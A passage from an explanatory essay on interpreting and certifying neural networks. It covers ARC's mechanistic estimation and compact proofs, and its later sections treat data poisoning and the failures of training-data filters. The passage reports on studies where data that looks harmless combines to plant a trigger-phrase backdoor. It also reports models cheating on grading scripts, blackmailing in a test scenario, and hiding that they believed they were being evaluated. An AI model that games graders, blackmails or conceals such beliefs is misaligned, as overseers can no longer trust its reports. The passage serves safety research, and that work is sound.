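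As Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

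These are toy networks, and one result suggests that language models could be easier to explain. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, presumably because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate. But there was no clear further drop after four gates, and nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models.

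Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions, and a theorem often has several proofs. A certificate needs only one explanation that is correct for every input in the stated range. Having several becomes a problem when researchers check an explanation on a sample and then rely on it elsewhere, because explanations that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs. It is also a problem if the specification concerns the model's internal reasoning, since one explanation of a circuit might describe an honest calculation and another a dishonest one.

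Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate. They also doubted that one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. They thought it more promising to require that an explanation account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and to test it in several independent ways.

As another check, *Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

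The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. Uncorrected tests on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews found activity that correlated with positive or negative reviews, and so did a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because activations carry some information about which words are in the sentence even when the weights are random, and the probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. Other researchers have found apparently meaningful sparse-autoencoder features in random networks.

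If an analysis finds nearly as much in a random network as in the trained one, it has found little that the network learned. This comparison eliminated some false discoveries from probes and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls the comparison a low bar. It recommends restricting methods that only predict to fewer kinds of explanation, and using more targeted interventions for redundant mechanisms.

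### Naming a part, predicting it and accounting for its effect

Researchers who say they understand a component may mean that they can name what it responds to, predict when it will be active, or explain its effect on the output. Each of these requires different evidence, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A component's description can be accurate without explaining what the component does. The automated description of the "John" neuron, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't include "John". Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. For a given prompt, only one feature in each group changed the model's output when they turned it down. When the prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, for example, several features looked as if they could be related to blue,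 but the researchers couldn't tell from the descriptions alone which one mattered.

Prediction is a harder test because it can fail. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then gave it to another model as a judge. The judge could distinguish passages in which the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. That is easier than distinguishing, say, passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. Even with 95% accuracy, most positive predictions can be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. If it is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flags correctly.

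The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real. It also shows that even a sample that large didn't contain the neurons' largest possible activations, so a proof couldn't use the sample's maximum as an upper bound.

The accuracy of such predictions depends on the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A certificate covering every English prompt would have to include jailbreaks, the inputs on which a description based on ordinary text is most likely to fail.

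Anthropic has also tried describing a model's whole internal state at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a list of activations into a paragraph of text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the paragraphs revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers had to confirm these cases with other methods, because the training rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activations and doesn't directly require the text to be true.

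To test whether a neuron's description accounts for its effects, Tigges and colleagues switched off the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced the neuron's real activations with estimates that a model made at each token from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is impressive for a short description in English, but the other 27% is also part of what the neuron does. Errors that are small for one neuron could add up across the hundreds of thousands that a large model needs for each token.

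Certifying a network requires an account of its parts' effects that holds for every input in the stated range. The account doesn't need to name each neuron's role. The proof for the two-neuron network would be just as valid if nobody had noticed that h1 counts inputs. If a proof replaces some neurons with simpler descriptions, it has to limit how far the real neurons can depart from those descriptions and the combined effect of those departures.

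Researchers need to name the parts of a model only when the specification refers to something inside it. For example, to prove that a model never asserts what it represents as false, they must first establish which activity represents falsehood. If they get that wrong, they could correctly prove that the model meets their specification and still have certified a model that lies.

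## Turning an explanation of the parts into a bound on the whole

Researchers who can describe what most of a model's neurons respond to may still be unable to say how often the model will be wrong. This suggests testing an explanation by using it to calculate a property of the whole model, then checking how accurate the result is and how much work it took. The result can be a proven bound, such as "at least 95% of answers are correct", or an unproven estimate.

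### Proofs built from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove bounds on the performance of 151 tiny transformers. Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

The models have one layer with a single attention head, and the researchers worked out how this head finds the largest number. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 5, 9, 60 and 12, nearly all the attention goes to 60. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 59, the split between them is about 77 to 23, so the output still favours 60, but by a smaller margin.

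Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any model of this design, the number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. The amount of arithmetic the program does is a good measure of the proof's length. The researchers wrote 102 versions, which use the explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
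|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. There are at most 64³, or about 260,000, ways to choose these three values. If the model handles the relevant simple inputs correctly, it also handles inputs with a mix of other values correctly. The proof is about four million times shorter than running every input, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The gap comes from inputs that the models get right without the proof showing it.

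The shortest proofs lose much more because the explanation is only approximately true. The models' weights contain the pattern the researchers found plus a remainder in which they could see no structure, and a valid proof has to assume that this remainder lowers accuracy as much as possible. Two proofs that simplified the same part of the network but bounded the remainder differently guaranteed accuracies of at least 63% and 0.0003%, compared with 1.6% for picking a number at random.

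Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle to using the method on larger models. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained 0.1 or −0.1 to a score. Unless someone can prove more about the signs, the bound has to allow for a total of 10 or −10, in case all the signs are the same. If the signs behaved like independent coin flips, the total would usually be between −2 and 2. In a deep network, later layers can widen the bound further, as happens with interval bounds.

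Researchers have also tried to explain other small models completely, including ones that match brackets, do modular addition or carry out more general group operations. But in January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still didn't think the field was close to fully understanding some models with only a few hundred weights.

### Estimating instead of proving

ARC responds to compounding errors by giving up the worst-case assumption. An estimator treats the 100 signs as independent unless someone finds a reason for them to agree, in which case it revises its answer. The result is a mechanistic estimate, which means the model's average behaviour is estimated from its weights and not by running it on sample inputs.

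We can do this exactly for the two-neuron network because it is so small. Let x and y each be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let s = x + y.

average of h1 = average of s = 1

average of h2 = average of max(0, s − 1) = 1/6

average output = 1 − 2 × 1/6 = 2/3

To get a typical error of 0.001 by sampling instead, we would need to run the network about 56,000 times.

The last line works because averages add up even when the quantities depend on each other. The middle line needs more than the average of s, because putting that average, 1, into max(0, s − 1) gives 0, which makes the estimated output 1 instead of 2/3. So an estimator also has to track how the values spread around their average.

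"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never relies on unchecked behaviour resembling behaviour that has been checked. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives a deliberately strange example. An explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the tests show the output for only those 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to extend the result to the others.

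This suits the problem ARC is worried about, a model that behaves well on every input anyone tests but badly on some untested ones. If the network always outputs 1, ARC thinks there must be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should get its answer from that explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is a more exact version of this belief. According to the conjecture, every network design has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of weights, that lets the estimator do at least as well as sampling. If the estimator gets about the time needed to run the network on N random inputs, its average squared error should be no larger than that of averaging N outputs.

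This leaves a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a question as well as a random input. The same explanation must then give good estimates on average over randomly chosen questions, and it is too short to list all the answers.

Sampling is hard to beat because random inputs are usually representative, but ARC expects an estimator to match it every time, and argues from cases like the following. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits would be expected to output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it exists because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include that fact and the estimator can calculate the effect. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, there is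 nothing further to explain, but the explanation can still identify the ten bits. The estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations, which takes less time than 10,000 samples.

A stronger version of the principle has already failed. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They hoped that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, and they found ones that did for several problems. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean.

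Hilton and colleagues had wanted a purely formal target because AI systems are much better at searching for something with an exact definition than for something "mechanistic". The counterexample rules out the strongest form of that hope. It does not affect the matching sampling principle, and they call it only a small negative update on their wider programme. They also think they should have left such a formal problem to AI, since it took them about a person-year.

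### What passes from layer to layer

The most complete success so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of neurons without attention. The weights are random, and each input number is drawn at random from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights.

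The algorithm works through the network once, but it passes along a description of how the activations are distributed instead of the activations for one input:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no connection with one another.
2. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum. The algorithm uses the weights to calculate the averages of these sums, how much they vary and how they vary together.
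3. Each neuron then applies max(0, total). If a total follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, the average after this step is about 0.40. For less tidy cases, the algorithm uses the first few terms of a series and drops the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and the average it reaches at the output is the estimate.

The algorithm has to track how neurons vary together because their averages don't show whether they will cancel out. Suppose two neurons each average 0.40 and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. If both respond to the same signal, the difference is always 0. If they respond to unrelated signals, the difference is often far from 0, and its positive part has a substantial average.

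The numbers in the description are called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants involve three or more neurons at a time. They are all zero if the activations follow a joint bell curve, so they measure how far the true distribution is from that shape. Tracking more orders takes more computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 different second-order cumulants and 2.8 million third-order ones.

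The algorithm can safely stop at low-order cumulants when the network is wide. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, and such sums are close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that tracking cumulants up to order K in a network of width n makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ. A simpler version of the algorithm did not achieve this because it dropped terms that describe a neuron's relation to itself. Unlike relations between different neurons, these don't weaken as the network gets wider, so the error from dropping them never shrinks. The final algorithm treats those terms separately.

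For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved this for neurons that apply a polynomial, and tested the usual kind, which apply max(0, total), by experiment. At width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

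### Why rare events benefit most

Sampling works worst when the event of interest is rare. In one experiment, the researchers changed the network's last step to output 1 if a total was above 3, and 0 otherwise. They then compared their algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of compute, enough for 5,695 samples.

Suppose the true probability is one in 570,000. There is a 99% chance that none of the 5,695 samples contains the event, in which case the estimate is zero. If one sample does contain it, the estimate is one in 5,695, which is 100 times too high. The algorithm can estimate the probability without observing the event, because it has a description of the whole distribution and can calculate how much of it lies above 3. At probabilities this low, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were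 nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

ARC is interested in mechanistic estimates mainly because they could help developers train models to avoid rare but disastrous responses. Ordinary training adjusts a model using the examples it has seen, so if a disastrous response never occurs in training, training never penalizes the model for it. A developer could instead train the model to lower a mechanistic estimate of how often the response *would* occur. Wu and colleagues tried training with a mechanistic estimate on a very small scale, teaching a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

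ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The algorithm drops high-order cumulants because they are tiny in a random network. But training selects weights for their combined effect on the output, so some high-order relationship may come to largely determine that output.

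ARC's proposed remedy is to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it appears, so that the estimator can follow the right relationships. Someone with only the finished weights might never find these relationships. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient inspection of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network could in principle be scrambled in the same way. A record of training would avoid this problem, if ARC can work out what to record. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the organisation doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

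Progress on other problems follows the same pattern. ARC has roughly matched or beaten sampling at estimating how many assignments satisfy a random 3-SAT puzzle, according to its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026). It has made less progress on random permanents, which count the ways to give n people one job each when the jobs each person can do are chosen at random. By late 2025, it had reported only partial progress on trained networks, for the case of a single very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights.

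### Counting surprise in three small trained networks

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The best-studied models read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights and two hidden neurons, a and b, and handles lists of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. ARC understood it well enough to build a perfect version by hand.

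After the first number: a = max(0, x₀) and b = max(0, −x₀), so a − b = x₀

After the second number: a = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and b = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

Score for the first position = a − b = x₁ − x₀

Score for the second position = b − a = x₀ − x₁

The first position gets the higher score exactly when x₁ is larger, which is when the first number is the second-largest. The trained model does nearly the same thing, but two of its coefficients that should be equal differ slightly. ARC used the size of the difference to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured. Estimating the rate that closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

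An explanation may give an accurate estimate and still be just a long list of facts about the weights. ARC checks for this with surprise accounting, which measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. Calling a coin flip correctly is one bit of surprise. Someone who expects a model to guess between two positions is surprised by one bit for every right answer, so 1,000 right answers in a row add up to 1,000 bits. An explanation removes that surprise but adds its own, since it relies on the weights having particular values.

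| What ARC had to check in the ten-weight model | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in 4 regions of the input | 4 bits |
| That two coefficients match to within 1 part in 2,048, in 2 regions | 22 bits |
| Errors that remain unexplained | About 0 bits |
| Total | About 40 bits |

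By this standard, an explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. In this case 40 bits is plausible, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. A list of every case in a deep network would not meet the standard, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights.

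The next model has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through every case was already too inefficient, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together. Their estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and they think they more or less understand the model.

The third model has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others store the maximum with a different number left out. These help find the second-largest number, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99%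 of the time.

But they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy well. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no obvious role, and most of the trained model's neurons don't correspond to any of the 22 hidden neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also only approximate, and nobody had worked out how the errors build up. Someone could explain convincingly how this model works and still be unable to calculate how often it fails. ARC says that an estimate as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough for this model and for most of the larger ones in the collection, even though the largest has only 1,408 weights.

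### Whether surprising behaviour always has a reason

ARC could be failing on these models because its methods are still immature, or because some networks have no compact explanation. ARC believes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, and it has tried to state a version of this that someone could prove or refute.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025) applies this to reversible circuits, which are built from simple logic gates that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs.

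Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which runs in polynomial time, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some text π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts C together with π
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no such text.

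Property P is the outrageous coincidence here. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 that do. The probability that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones. The text π would contain this reason, and V would check it.

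For emergence, this means that any sufficiently striking property of a whole would have a short reason in the arrangement of its parts, and someone could check that reason without running the system on every input. Bedau's weak emergence would then apply only to less surprising facts, such as which output a circuit gives for one particular input.

The reason need not be a proof, though. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. The first n bits don't affect how the output ends, so only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle n bits matter. If the scrambling is random, each setting has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so there is about a 37% chance that none does and the circuit has the property. Because V has to accept every circuit with the property, it probably has to accept this structure as a reason, even though most circuits like this lack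 the property. Checking whether a particular one has it might still require trying all 2ⁿ settings. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false.

There is little direct evidence for or against the conjecture. Neyman, who works at ARC, reported experiments in which small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but large circuits could be different. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, in which V rejects a fraction of the circuits without the property that can be raised from 99% to as close to 100% as desired. This brings the conjecture closer to NP = coNP, and the post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. The argument doesn't get as far as NP = coNP,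 because V may become exponentially slower as the fraction it fails to reject shrinks.

The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026, and it may remain so. A disproof would also show that P and NP are different, which no one has yet proved. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, no one can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

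An answer about reversible circuits also wouldn't transfer directly to AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, began to address this by working out which random neural networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Very wide, deep networks do if the function each neuron applies averages zero over a bell curve. The usual function, max(0, total), doesn't average zero, but subtracting about 0.40 from it makes it do so. They propose a version of the conjecture for such networks, in which the coincidence is that none of a given set of inputs makes every output negative. They think that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and if it is false, it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and probably exist inside AI models.

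I find it plausible that most striking behaviour in trained networks has a reason, if only because training produced it. But the conjecture is only that a reason exists. A developer also has to find it, and the undetectable backdoors show that a short reason can exist that no efficient search will find.

### What a developer could claim about a rare catastrophe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent will ever run a command that wipes a hospital's records. A proof covering every input up to a given length would let the developer say that, within that length, the agent never will, whoever is writing the prompts. Nobody can produce such a proof from the weights of a language model. A weaker proof that only bounds how often the agent runs the command is useful only if the bound is extremely tight. The 95.3% bound for the tiny transformers allows failure on nearly one input in twenty,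 while the developer may care about a failure on one in a billion.

With a good mechanistic estimator, the developer could say "we expect this in about one in a billion replies to ordinary users". That would be very valuable, and testing could hardly provide it, but it is a much weaker claim than "never". At a billion replies a day, that rate means about one disaster a day, so the developer would want to train it down much further. An average over ordinary prompts is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers. If a trigger phrase turns up in one prompt in a trillion, the estimated rate may be tiny and correct, but an attacker who knows the phrase can set off the command every time.

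The developer would also need a program that recognises catastrophes. Such a program is easy to write if the catastrophe is a specific command, but a capable model might fool one that judges harm in general. The estimator also needs a description of the prompts users will send, which nobody can deduce from the weights. Training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but it hasn't shaped the users, so ARC is willing to learn this description from samples.

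Even for ordinary prompts, the estimate could be badly wrong about a particular model, because the matching sampling principle guarantees accuracy only on average. Suppose the command runs only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one prompt in a million. If the conditions are independent, the command runs for one prompt in 10¹⁸, and an estimator that uses this structure can estimate each condition's rate from only a few million samples. But if a shared cause makes all three hold together, the true rate could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC accepts that checking neurons one at a time would miss this kind of coordination, and wants to build estimates from pieces that are simple and independent. It doesn't yet have a way to find such pieces in a trained language model.

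## Experiments in which harmless parts made a harmful whole

Checking neurons one at a time can miss a danger that depends on several of them together, and checking training data in batches has the same problem. Developers often search each batch for bad examples, or train a model on it and see how that model behaves, and then use every batch that passes. This is enough only if combining harmless batches always gives a harmless model.

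When a model trained on data that passed a check turns out bad, the check may have missed something that a better one would catch. The failure is one of composition only if each batch was harmless on its own, because then no check of separate batches could have found the fault.

### Clean data that switched on a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced failures of composition. In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael,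 and never when it mentioned another name or none.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% when all were clean, 0% when all were poisoned, and 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. Longer training doesn't explain the effect, because the poisoned lists alone produced no German even when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as the largest mixture. When the training prompts contained no names, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

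Answering Michael in German is harmless, but the same thing happened in an experiment with misbehaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks by exploiting the way they were graded. Each came with a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary system prompt.

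Clarke and colleagues then asked general questions unrelated to the tasks. Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and a model trained only on the cheating examples did so 6.7% of the time. When cheating examples made up just 20% of the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. That model's rate under an ordinary prompt was 4.5%, so a developer who didn't test with the inoculation prompt would have seen nothing unusual. Under a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but was worded differently, the rate was 9.5%.

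The effect isn't limited to language models. The researchers took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch and with correct labels, raised that share to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depends on which clean data the developer adds.

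### Why dilution can strengthen the poison

Every poisoned list includes both the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael, and either could account for the German teacher's influence. If a student model is trained only on poisoned lists, nothing in the data separates the two. Clean lists include the same task but lack the teacher's influence, so adding them leaves the name as the explanation.

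Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, a method that fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Let t be the share of the trait that the student attributes to the task and g the share it attributes to the name, where 1 is the whole trait. With P poisoned examples and C clean examples of the same kind, the student chooses t and g to make this total as small as possible:

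P(1 − t − g)² + C·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, which have both features. The second is the error on clean examples, where any share given to the task is a mistake. The last two are the penalty for changing the model.

The constant a is much smaller than c because the network represents the task far more strongly than it represents a single name. If it represents the task 5.5 times as strongly, the task needs a coefficient only 1/5.5 as large to have the same effect. The penalty depends on the square of the coefficient, so it is about 30 times smaller.

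At the minimum, slightly changing t or g makes no difference to the total, which gives:

P(1 − t − g) = (a + C)·t = c·g

g = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C))

Ordinary chat prompts can mention Michael but don't ask for lists of numbers, so only g affects how the student answers them. The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Task's share, t | Name's share, g |
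|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the student learns the trait but ties it to a task that never comes up in conversation. Clean data makes it harder for the student to fit its training data that way.

The formula accounts for several other results. Unrelated clean data doesn't contain the task, so adding it leaves g at 0.03. As expected, replacing all the clean lists in the German experiment with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%. The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, since with 100 of them g can't exceed 1/16 however much clean data the developer adds. In practice, Qwen3-8B needed about 500.

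But the formula gets some things wrong. It implies that poisoned lists alone should have almost no effect in any quantity, yet a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from 50,000 of them. It also implies that more of both kinds of data should strengthen the trait, but when the teacher was misaligned instead of German, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, and Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with the simplest one, plain gradient descent on small random batches. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right. It explains the general shape of the results, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether a particular mixture is safe.

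The poison and the clean data are like the two outputs that reveal a message only when combined. The clean data has no fault for an inspection to find, and training on the poison alone shows little. Testing a model trained on the full mixture can reveal the problem, but only if the tests include the trigger or something like it.

All this evidence comes from small models and purpose-built data, and even there the effect isn't universal. When the researchers used risky financial advice as the poison, they found no case in which clean data was needed to make the model misaligned, because the advice usually did so by itself.

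### Removing bad examples without removing the trait

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) reports that when a model picks up a bad habit in training, deleting the examples that show it and training again often works surprisingly poorly. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies, which are often written by another model, called the teacher.

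The researchers studied three traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year is really 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress after repeatedly being told that an answer was wrong. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model without these traits. In some runs they used the replies in Olmo's training data, and in others they used replies that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the same prompts.

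The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's replies but not with Olmo's, so they came mainly from the replies. The distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model had written the replies.

The next step was to find out which replies mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the replies mentioned a date.

| Replies in the date cases | Replies in all other cases | Date confusion |
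|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Blackmail followed the same pattern in the 540 cases where a reply involved role-play. Replacing a small part of the data removed the trait, but deleting that part had almost no effect.

Deletion may leave the habit in place because a student with no examples about dates has to work out how to treat them from Gemini's other 9,266 replies, which apparently lead it to the same habit. Replacement may work because it gives the student a different habit to copy. Similarly, in networks with self-repair, one neuron can take over from another that a researcher has removed.

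This is a failure of composition if each remaining reply is free of the trait but together they suggest the sort of assistant that would have it. The replies may instead include mild signs of the trait that the filter missed, in which case the parts weren't harmless and a better filter would help. Google DeepMind can't yet tell which is the case. Some evidence suggests that better filtering would be difficult. Blackmail increased when Gemini's replies were used for just 89 prompts in which either model refused a request, less than 1% of the data, and most people wouldn't think to look there.

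These preliminary results come from an informal research update that tested one student model and used other AI models to score the answers. Even so, they weaken the common safety argument that deleting every visible example of a trait from the training data keeps the trait out of the model. A developer who has done this still has to test the model for the trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

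A teacher model can pass on a trait even when nothing in its replies relates to that trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could spread in the same way. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same or nearly the same weights. Google DeepMind's result must have a different cause, since its teacher and student were different models.

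This transfer looked mysterious at first, but it can now be explained in terms of the network's parts. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the transfer in two open models to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations. Telling a teacher model to love owls has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. The number lists the teacher then writes carry traces of the vector, which a student built from the same weights can pick up. A human reviewer would have approved every list, because only a closely related model could pick up the trait.

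Traits can also pass from teacher to student through examples that contain no violations. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) started with a teacher model trained to favour gambles. The teacher sometimes made up justifications for breaking a rule against them. In one training set, it wrote only about dilemmas where both options were allowed, so none of its answers broke a rule. Students trained on its reasoning could still learn to rationalise breaking the rule when one applied. Koghuashvili confirmed that motivated reasoning transfers in three small models from different families. A reviewer could probably detect the fault in the reasoning by looking for slanted arguments as well as forbidden answers.

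### Narrow training with broad effects

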